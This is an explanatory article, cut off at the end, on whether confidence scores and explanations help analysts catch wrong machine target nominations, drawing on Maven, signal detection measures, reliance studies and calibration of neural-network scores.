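# Whether confidence scores and explanations help analysts reject wrong machine target nominations

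## What an analyst is asked to do with a machine's target nomination

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and labels military objects in sensor data, such as vehicles in drone video or launchers in satellite pictures. Armed forces use it, along with software that sifts communications and location records, to produce target nominations, which are proposals that the military treat a particular object, place or person as a target. A human reviewer, usually an intelligence analyst, must then pass on the right nominations and reject the wrong ones. A nomination is wrong if the software has mislabelled its subject, for example by labelling a crane truck as a rocket launcher or listing a shopkeeper as a fighter.

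Along with a label, designers of these systems can show the analyst a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely the label is to be right. They can also add an explanation, such as a highlighted patch of the picture, a comparison image or a written reason. They hope that both will help the analyst catch more of the system's errors.

Software screens the data first because there is too much for analysts to look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to get through a single day of its imagery. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to deal with the same problem in drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that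 puts sensor feeds, machine detections and strike planning on one map. According to CSIS, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed without it.

### One nomination, from satellite to reviewer

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a road junction in a wood. Some minutes later, a box labelled "missile launcher, 0.92" appears around a long vehicle on an analyst's screen.

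In a satellite image where each pixel is half a metre wide on the ground, a vehicle 12 metres long and 3 metres wide takes up 24 by 6 pixels. That is enough to show a long body and perhaps a gap behind the cab, but not how the load is fastened down.

The image then goes through a detector, a neural network that its developers have trained on many thousands of pictures in which people had drawn boxes around objects and labeled them. For each patch of the new image that might contain an object, the network computes a score for every label on its list. The software keeps the label with the highest score and drops the detection if that score is below a cut-off. A typical detector can only choose from its list, so if the list doesn't include logging trucks, the detector will either label a logging truck as the most similar military object or not report it.

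Commercial satellite firms sell detections of this kind. Planet's customer help page, *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?*, says that scores range from 0.3 to 1 and describes the score as an indication of how likely the detection is to be a true positive, meaning a real one. A customer might well read 0.92 as 92 chances in 100. That is correct only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the detector is right. Even then, eight out of every hundred nominations like the launcher are wrong, and an analyst cannot tell from the score which eight they are.

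The analyst can see the picture, the box, the label, the score, and the place and time of the photograph on the screen, and can also draw on other sources. CSIS reports that the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024. The map in such a system can include drone video, signals intelligence and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which produces detailed ground images that do not look like photographs and take training to read. Military Intelligence (2023), a US Army professional journal, also describes targeting teams that compile electronic target folders to support nomination and validation. In the invented launcher example, the analyst could ask whether the vehicle stood at the junction last week, whether radar shows metal under the tarpaulin, or whether anyone has a file on a missile unit nearby.

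The analyst cannot find out from the desk whether the vehicle is a decoy or has driven off since the satellite passed. The analyst will also rarely know whether the training pictures included this model of launcher half under trees, or which features of the patch raised the score to 0.92. The gap in the training pictures is a practical worry, as Pierson (2026) explains in *Sensing the Threat*. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and maps, points out that "tank" or "truck" is often a good enough label for general analysis, while targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Adversaries modify their equipment and practise deception, so a model that learned from a fixed set of pictures goes out of date. Pierson adds that security classification rules routinely keep developers away from the images they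 would need to retrain it.

If the analyst accepts the nomination, it goes to other people for review. *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, an article for US field artillery officers, lists the steps in order as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation, with separate lists for anything under a restriction. Vetting is a check on whether the intelligence about the target is sound. Validation is a check on whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives and be lawful. In the six-phase cycle that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach, target development and prioritisation are the second phase and the commander's decision is the fourth, so the analyst is not the last safeguard. But deciding whether the long vehicle is a launcher is the analyst's job more than that of anyone later in the chain. A vetter who opens the file afterwards is likely to see that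 a colleague has already confirmed the target, while the analyst had only the machine's confidence score.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In this system, the software highlights images, analysts review them, decision-makers choose targets, units fire, and analysts then examine the damage. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than two thousand. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people shared that load evenly, and each decision needed only one of them, they would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough to look at the box marking an object and its confidence score but hardly enough to find last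 week's image and compare it.

Software can also nominate people as targets, based on their communications, emissions, location records or contacts. NATO counts persons and groups of people among possible targets, along with objects and structures, though the United States uses a narrower definition. In a signals-based nomination, the screen might show a name, a phone number and "militant, 0.92". The analyst can look up where the phone has been and whom it called, and can try to confirm that it belongs to the person named. A sharp enough photograph might establish what a truck is carrying, but no picture would establish that someone is a militant, because membership of an armed group depends on the person's role. Call and location records may not settle it either, since a fighter's cousin, landlord or taxi driver can leave much the same records as the fighter. The best-known example of such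 software is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press reports in 2024, rated residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants.

### Four outcomes

A nomination is either right or wrong, and the analyst either accepts it or rejects it.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right nomination | A real target goes forward | Underreliance: the analyst discards a real target |
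| Wrong nomination | Overreliance: an error goes forward | The analyst stops an error |

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Psychologists who study automation also call these misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Some authors use the term as another name for overreliance, but automation bias is only one possible cause of overreliance, which is the acceptance of a wrong nomination. An analyst who studies the launcher for ten minutes and accepts it because the decoy is convincing has passed on an error without automation bias.

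An analyst's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they reject wrong nominations. Suppose that 92 of 100 nominations are right and eight are wrong. An analyst who accepts all of them is correct 92 times but catches none of the errors. One who rejects all of them catches all eight errors but also discards 92 real targets. Neither analyst has distinguished right nominations from wrong ones, which is why researchers separate sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, from criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes.

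People who have watched military AI closely disagree about whether analysts more often trust its recommendations too much or too little. In the AI Now Institute's presentation of *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that people tend to accept algorithmic recommendations without corroborating the evidence. In imagery analysis, by contrast, Pierson sees analysts who are personally accountable for their judgments, validate by hand, and treat software as merely advisory even where it outperforms human-only work.

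Anecdotes describe users both readily accepting and rejecting the machine's output. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, relays an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Special operators in Somalia, by contrast, found the first version useless and disconnected it. That was reasonable, since its detections were wrong more than half the time, though the algorithms later spotted a person hiding in bushes during a raid whom every human screener had missed. The officer's speed alone is little evidence of error, because the detections may have been correct. Counting wrongful acceptances or wrongful rejections requires knowing what was actually on the ground.

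One fatal mistake does not fit in the table. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If the software's output was simply "vehicle", it was correct, and the mistake was people's judgement of what the vehicle was doing there. A confidence score or explanation for that label would not have corrected their judgement.

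### The argument for scores and explanations

Researchers who favor showing analysts more information claim that people can tell from calibrated scores when to doubt a machine's advice, and can see from explanations why it is wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reports an experiment with a simulated task of choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions, sets out the reasoning for both claims.

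The reasoning about scores starts from theories of attention, which hold that people look where they expect to find something useful. A low score raises the expected value of checking. An analyst with fifty nominations and an hour can then spend ten minutes on the one marked 0.55 and a few seconds on the one marked 0.98, and should catch more errors than a colleague who divides the hour evenly. An explanation helps once the analyst has begun to check. If it lays out the grounds for the nomination, the analyst can look for a mistake in them, such as a pine's shadow identified as a launch tube. The two might also work together, with a low score directing the analyst to the explanation when an error is most likely.

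Scores help only if wrong nominations receive lower numbers than right ones and the analyst responds to a low number by looking harder. An analyst who rejects everything below 0.6 will discard real targets along with the errors. If the launcher in the invented example is really a logging truck, its score of 0.92 will have discouraged the analyst from examining a nomination that needed checking.

An explanation helps an analyst reject a wrong nomination only if it contains a detail that would be different if the nomination were wrong, and the analyst has an independent way to recognise the difference. A note reading "long chassis, cylindrical load, military road nearby" fits a truck full of logs about as well as it fits a launcher.

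### What is public about Maven's screen

Many people were using the Maven Smart System by late 2026. It runs in every US combatant command, the major headquarters that direct American operations, Manson said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

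Much less is public about what these users see. The fullest account comes from CSIS, which drew on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Computer-vision models find potential targets in satellite or drone feeds, and each appears inside a yellow box. Users can validate the labels the models assign. They can also select a target, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same program. An algorithm ranks the weapons. CSIS doesn't mention a confidence score beside the box or an explanation of why the models flagged the target.

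Other descriptions also leave unclear what analysts learn about the certainty of a detection. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* covers the agency's Maven detections and a pilot programme for accrediting computer-vision models, but does not address this. It does say that Maven detections feed into multiple other platforms, so different users may see the same detection presented differently. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* asserts that models beneath the Maven interface assign confidence scores to potential detections. That is very plausible, since nearly every detector computes such a score, but the score can help analysts only if they see it.

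Some of this silence is deliberate. Probasco considered it inappropriate to publish details of a system in operational use. Kraus notes that Project Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and that its budget is classified. No US official publicly tied Maven to individual strikes until 2024, when one did so for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed a civilian, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Pierson writes that there is "limited doctrine" for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations, which suggests that analysts who see a score have little official guidance on what to do with it. It is not publicly known whether a Maven user faced with the launcher would see "0.92", a word such as "high", or only the yellow box.

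## Rejecting more nominations and rejecting the right ones

An analyst who rejects more nominations overall will catch more wrong ones, even if the display does not make errors easier to see. Rejecting a random third of nominations would stop about a third of the errors, but it would also reject about a third of the real targets. A confidence score or explanation therefore helps with wrong nominations only if the analyst rejects a larger share of them without also rejecting a larger share of the correct ones. Many experiments on machine advice use looser measures, and a display can do well on those while more errors get through.

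### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory defines sensitivity and criterion exactly. Suppose that every vehicle an analyst examines gives a weak or strong impression of being a launcher. Launchers give stronger impressions than trucks on average, but a launcher half hidden under trees may give a weak one, and a truck with a cylindrical load may give a strong one. A plot of how often each strength occurs would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, one for trucks and one for launchers.

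Sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the analyst is guessing. The criterion is the strength of impression above which the analyst says "target". *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) sets out the four possible outcomes: a hit (yes to a target), a miss (no to a target), a false alarm (yes to something else) and a correct rejection (no to something else). In nomination review, a false alarm means accepting a wrong nomination and a miss means rejecting a correct one.

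An analyst with a d′ of 1 whose criterion lies halfway between the peaks says yes to 69 percent of targets and 31 percent of non-targets. The figures are 50 and 16 percent if the criterion is half a standard deviation above the midpoint, and 84 and 50 percent if it is half a standard deviation below. The analyst's eyesight and training are the same in all three cases, but someone who counted only the errors stopped would think the analyst much better at the job with the highest criterion.

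One can also work backwards from the rates. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The second quantity, c, locates the criterion. It is zero at the halfway point and grows as the analyst becomes stricter.

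### Twelve radar analysts

Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*. The experimenters placed 10 to 18 objects in each radar image, some targets and some distractors, arranged according to common combat doctrine. The analysts clicked on everything they took for a target. In some blocks of 12 images, red rectangles marked the objects a simulated ATR system had picked out, and the experimenters told the analysts whether 80, 50 or 33 percent of the rectangles were right. For comparison, each analyst also worked through mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles.

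Reliability here means the share of rectangles that enclosed a real target. It can differ greatly from the share of targets that the software finds. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that recognises 95 percent of threats and passes 95 percent of harmless bags. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, only 16 percent of its alarms are real.

The table shows the Israeli analysts' hit and false-alarm rates without and with the rectangles, and the d′ and c values calculated from those group rates.

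| Rectangles that were right | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.576 → 0.710 | 0.177 → 0.273 | 1.12 → 1.16 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.691 → 0.686 | 0.236 → 0.233 | 1.22 → 1.21 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| 33% | 0.659 → 0.524 | 0.258 → 0.208 | 1.06 → 0.87 | 0.12 → 0.38 |

In the 80 percent row, for instance, z(0.71) is 0.553 and z(0.273) is −0.604, which gives a d′ of 1.16 with the aid. Without it, the corresponding values are 0.192 and −0.927, which give 1.12. The analysts found many more targets with the rectangles, but they also marked many more distractors, and their ability to tell the two apart barely changed. Their criterion did change, since they demanded less evidence when they knew that most rectangles were right and more when they knew that most were wrong.

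The evidence that sensitivity (d′) did not change is weaker than the evidence that the criterion shifted. Setter and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the change in d′ and described the changes as close to zero. But they tested whether the change differed between the three reliability levels, which is not quite the same as testing whether the aid made a difference, and with 12 people they could easily have missed a modest effect. Their d′ table also contains an error. At 80 percent reliability, it lists 1.789 with the aid and 1.581 without, but gives the difference as −0.208, even though the differences for hits and false alarms are calculated as aided minus unaided. The signs are also reversed in the other two d′ rows. Either the column headings are swapped or the subtraction was reversed, so the figures don't show whether d′ rose or fell with the aid.

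Another limitation is that the false-alarm rate covers all distractors, including those without a rectangle, so it is unclear how many of the software's wrong nominations the analysts rejected.

Relaxing the criterion was reasonable, because if four rectangles in five are right, a rectangle is itself evidence of a target. Setter and colleagues argue that a shifting criterion could even improve performance. Their analysts had only one reliability figure for a whole block. If the software attached a valid confidence level to each item, analysts could relax their criterion for the items most likely to be targets, and hits would rise without a matching rise in false alarms.

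Confidence scores can improve discrimination even when the analyst is no better at reading radar. Suppose there are 100 objects with high scores, 80 of them targets, and 100 with low scores, 20 of them targets. An analyst who treats the high-scoring objects as laxly as the Israelis did with the 80 percent aid, and the low-scoring ones as strictly as they did without it, marks 68 of the 100 targets and 20 of the 100 distractors. An analyst who is strict throughout marks 58 and 18. Using the scores therefore adds ten correct detections and about two false alarms, and raises d′ over the whole set from 1.12 to 1.33.

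Along with that improvement, the relaxed analyst accepts more of the errors with high scores, such as a logging truck marked "missile launcher, 0.92". Of the 20 high-scoring distractors, the relaxed analyst accepts five or six, while the strict one would accept three or four. The argument also depends on people using scores in this orderly way, and Du and colleagues note that experiments on showing people such likelihoods have had mixed results.

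### How accuracy can rise while more errors get through

In a hypothetical batch of 100 nominations, ten are wrong. An analyst reviews the batch first without a new display and then with it, remembering nothing from the first round.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations accepted, of 90 | 85 | 88 |
| Wrong nominations accepted, of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 89 | 90 |
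| Errors caught | 4 | 2 |

The display slightly improves overall accuracy, but the analyst catches half as many errors, and sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.34 to 1.17. The share of wrong nominations among those that go forward rises from 6 in 91 to 8 in 96.

When most of the advice is right, accepting more of it raises accuracy. If 90 percent of nominations are right and an analyst accepts a fraction *a* of them at random, the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8*a*. Accepting all of them instead of half raises expected accuracy from 50 to 90 percent, even though the analyst hasn't evaluated any nomination.

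The display's value depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With it, analysts discarded three fewer real targets but passed two more wrong nominations, so it does net harm if passing a wrong nomination is more than one and a half times as bad as discarding a right one. Plain accuracy weights the two mistakes equally, which few people would accept when a nomination may lead to a strike.

The same pattern has turned up with real people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. The second group made more correct decisions, 66.9 percent against 61.8 in the first. They accepted more of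 the right advice, 77.4 percent against 67.8, but rejected less of the wrong advice, 35.4 percent against 43.8.

With the fuller display, people accepted right advice 9.6 points more often and rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. These changes are similar in size, as they would be if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whatever it advised. The drop in rejections is less certain than the rise in acceptances, because a comparison of all four groups found no detectable difference on wrong advice. Still, nothing suggests that the fuller display made errors easier to spot.

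Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance", their main outcome, as the share of final decisions that were correct. Appropriate reliance rose by that definition, but a reader who took the phrase in its usual, case-by-case sense would misunderstand the result.

### Measures that keep the two apart

The simplest remedy is to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the invented batch, the display raises acceptance of right nominations from 94 to 98 percent and of wrong ones from 60 to 80 percent, so it is not a safeguard against wrong nominations.

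Researchers do not report such figures consistently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, which does not by itself show whether they agreed when it was right.

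For Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, even separate acceptance rates are too coarse. An analyst who accepts a right nomination may have changed their mind because of it, or may have thought the same all along. To find out which, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide alone, see the advice and then decide again. They count only the cases in which the advice contradicts the first decision, and compute two ratios:

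Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was first wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person stood by a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the person was first right and the advice wrong

In nomination review the advice is always "this is a target", so both ratios cover only objects the analyst would have dismissed unaided. RAIR is the share of real targets among these that the analyst accepts after seeing the nomination. RSR is the share of wrong nominations among them that the analyst still dismisses. Suppose the analyst in the invented batch would have dismissed 12 real targets and five of the wrong nominations unaided, and accepts every nomination they would have judged a target unaided. Then the display raises RAIR from 7 in 12 to 10 in 12 and cuts RSR from 4 in 5 to 2 in 5.

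Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment in which 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30 to 39 percent. RSR fell from 72 to 69 percent, which could be chance, so they concluded that people had not merely become more willing to accept advice. But the two ratios can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included example cases had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

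RSR leaves out every wrong nomination that the analyst would also have got wrong alone, such as a convincing decoy. This is a serious gap for targeting, because those may well be the errors for which an explanation is most needed. RSR also requires analysts to make a first judgement before they see the machine's label, whereas an analyst using a system like Maven typically first sees the vehicle with a box already around it. RSR is useful for finding out whether a display leads people to abandon correct doubts, but the plain acceptance rate for wrong nominations better measures how many errors go forward.

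In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. If 92 nominations in 100 are right and the analyst has no information that distinguishes the other eight, accepting all of them gives the highest accuracy, but under the usual definition eight of those acceptances count as overreliance. The car buyers are also hard to classify. They would have scored 75 percent by always following the AI, which suggests that they relied on it too little, but even with the fuller display they accepted about 65 percent of its wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

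Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information perfectly. They then limit the ideal decision-maker to following the AI as often as the real person did when the person and the AI disagreed. The resulting drop in the ideal decision-maker's payoff is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The remaining gap between the limited ideal and the real person is "discrimination loss", which comes from following the advice in the wrong cases. This split is close to the one between criterion and sensitivity, but has the advantage of measuring both losses in payoffs. An evaluator could therefore set a much larger penalty for wrongly accepting a target than for losing one. However, someone has to choose those penalties and know how a perfectly rational reviewer would have read the same screen.

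### Trust ratings and prediction tasks

A trust questionnaire is much easier to run than any of this because it doesn't require knowing what was on the ground. But trust is mostly associated with acceptance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), while people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. If the same holds for analysts, a display that led them to check the imagery could get a lower trust rating.

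*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that choosing an explanation by how much people trust it can mean choosing one with which they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Participants judged whether the fat content of a photographed plate of food exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time gave its answer with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of plates it classed as similar. People trusted the AI more with the ingredient list, rating it 3.68 out of 5 against 3.44, and 63 percent preferred the list. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48 percent of the time with the list, compared with 63 percent with the pictures. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference.

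The same experimenters also tested a common proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. Researchers use such tasks to find out whether an explanation makes a model understandable. The photographs were the same and the explanations nearly the same, but people doing the prediction task trusted and preferred the version with similar pictures. They predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either version. The prediction task therefore reversed the ranking on trust and did not show the difference in catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

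Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the reason is effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but someone who only has to judge a plate of food can glance at the recommendation and move on. When the researchers had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar pictures, as in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention. If a developer sits beside an analyst and asks for a running commentary, the analyst may likewise check more carefully than when working alone with 72 seconds for each decision.

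## What a confidence score means and when it can be believed

Whether wrong nominations tend to score lower than right ones depends on how the software computes the score and how closely the scene resembles the pictures its developers used.

### Where the number comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw output, or logit, for each label on its list. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into positive fractions that add up to 1:

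score of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*) over all labels

Suppose the logits for the long vehicle at the road junction are 4.0 for "missile launcher", 1.2 for "tanker truck" and 0.5 for "bus". Their exponentials are 54.60, 3.32 and 1.65, which add up to 59.57. The score for "missile launcher" is therefore 54.60 ÷ 59.57, or 0.92.

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits. If the vehicle looked much less like anything on the list and all three logits fell by 5, "missile launcher" would still score 0.92. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains that softmax measures how likely one known class is relative to the other known classes, so a network may give an unknown object a high score. Some networks instead use a sigmoid function, which converts each logit separately. A sigmoid would give the launcher 0.98 in the original case and 0.27 after the logits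 fell. That makes unfamiliar objects easier to reject, but a sigmoid score isn't necessarily the probability that the label is right either.

A detector also has to find the object. Many detectors compute an objectness score, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes as the model's confidence that a box contains some object, whatever its label. They may produce thousands of boxes for one image, many of them overlapping, and then remove near-duplicates and boxes that score below a threshold. A higher threshold gives the analyst fewer false detections but more missed targets. Missed objects have no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so the analyst cannot use the displayed scores to judge what the detector missed.

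Training tends to push scores too high. Developers train a classifier by penalising it for giving the correct label a low score. Once it labels nearly every training picture correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by moving its scores closer to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on new pictures fell from 29 to 27 percent while the penalty on those pictures rose. Choosing the most accurate version would therefore have meant accepting less trustworthy scores.

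### Calibration

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *p*, the share of outputs with that score that are right equals *p*:

P(label is right | score = *p*) = *p*

To test whether confidence scores are calibrated, developers run the system on labelled pictures that were not used in training and sort its outputs into bins by score. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the score. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident.

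Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, one takes the gap between accuracy and average score, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

Suppose 600 nominations have an average score of 0.95 and 87 percent of them are right, while another 400 have an average score of 0.75 and 72 percent of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.06.

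A low ECE can hide poor calibration in a small bin. If 20 outputs in 1,000 scored 0.99 and only half of them were right, they would add less than 0.01 to the ECE, even though an analyst is least likely to question errors with such high scores. Most detector scores cluster near zero, so a good ECE may mostly describe boxes that fall below the threshold and never reach an analyst.

The result also depends on what counts as "right". Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this standard works badly for people in thermal images from drones. If the true box is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a prediction that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of only 0.30, so it counts as an error even though it is on the person. Training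 a detector to match its scores to this standard made calibration worse than it was without that training. For example, calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images where people stood out least from the background. A more forgiving measure of distance between boxes corrected much of this. An analyst, however, wants to know whether the vehicle is a launcher, and a score that is well calibrated for box placement may not be calibrated for that.

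### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax:

new score of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z* ÷ *T*) over all labels

A *T* above 1 brings the scores closer together. With a *T* of 2, the launcher's score drops from 0.92 to 0.70. Developers try values of *T* on labelled pictures they have held back and keep the value with the smallest penalty. The highest-scoring label stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

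Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well for Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, cutting the ECE of the 110-layer network from 12.7 to 1.0 percent and that of a network for identifying bird species from 9.2 to 1.9 percent. The ECE of a network for identifying car models fell less, from 4.3 to 2.4 percent. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) tried standard methods on MSTAR, a widely used collection of radar images of military vehicles, and temperature scaling did best. When the network had only a tenth of the training images, a rival method, which averages over many ways of dividing the scores into bins, had an ECE of 0.30 or 0.06 depending on one setting. A developer with few labelled radar images to check against could easily choose the wrong setting.

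### Resolution

Scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 nominations, 900 of them right. One scores every nomination 0.9, so its scores don't help an analyst find the 100 wrong ones. The other scores 800 nominations 0.98, of which 784 are right, and 200 nominations 0.58, of which 116 are right. Both systems have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

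If every score is 0.9, an analyst who has time to check 200 nominations thoroughly can do no better than pick them at random, and will come across about 20 of the 100 errors. With the varied scores, the analyst can check the 200 low-scoring nominations and come across 84 errors. The varied scores have better resolution, meaning that they better separate right outputs from wrong ones. The other 16 errors are among the nominations marked 0.98.

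Recalibration does little for resolution. If a system gives every output a score of 0.99 and is right nine times in ten, temperature scaling can bring the scores down to 0.9, but it can't show which outputs are wrong. A system that gives its right outputs 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95 is badly overconfident, yet an analyst who knew this pattern could sort them perfectly. Researchers often measure separation with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

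A score may also help analysts detect one kind of error but not another. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026) describes a detector for aerial images that spreads its estimate of where each edge of an object lies over several positions. Boxes were more accurate when these estimates were more concentrated (concentration had a correlation of −0.76 with the error). That would help an analyst find badly drawn boxes. But the correlation was calculated only for detections that matched a real object, so it offers no evidence that the same signal would reveal that an accurately boxed logging truck had been mistaken for a target.

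### Rare targets

The chance that a detection is real depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. By Bayes' rule:

P(target | detection) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

A hypothetical detector examines 10,000 objects. It finds 90 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other objects.

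| Base rate | Targets detected | False detections | Chance that a detection is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 of 10 | about 100 of 9,990 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. The same arithmetic makes most airport scanner alarms false, and it also applies to confidence scores. Suppose developers calibrated the launcher score on pictures in which one vehicle in ten was a launcher, so that 0.92 meant odds of 11.5 to 1. An armed force then uses the software in a region where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher. The odds before seeing the picture fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 999, a factor of 111. If launchers and trucks each look the same in the region as they did in the calibration pictures, a score of 0.92 now means odds of about 0.1 to 1, or a 9 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

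Correcting the score for a new base rate takes one line of arithmetic, but someone has to supply that rate. Forces that have just begun to search an area often don't know it, because they are still trying to find out how many launchers are there.

### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military case of misplaced confidence comes from a US Air Force test. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021) relays an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Testers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and was used to search for one surface-to-surface missile. The program did well under those ideal conditions. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was used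 to search for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", but he put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent".

The second figure can be read in two ways, and the program was badly overconfident on either. Simpson may have meant that the average score was 0.9. In that case it exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points, and the ECE must have been at least 0.65, compared with 0.17 for the worst uncalibrated network that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested. Simpson may instead have meant that the program gave a high score to nine outputs in ten.

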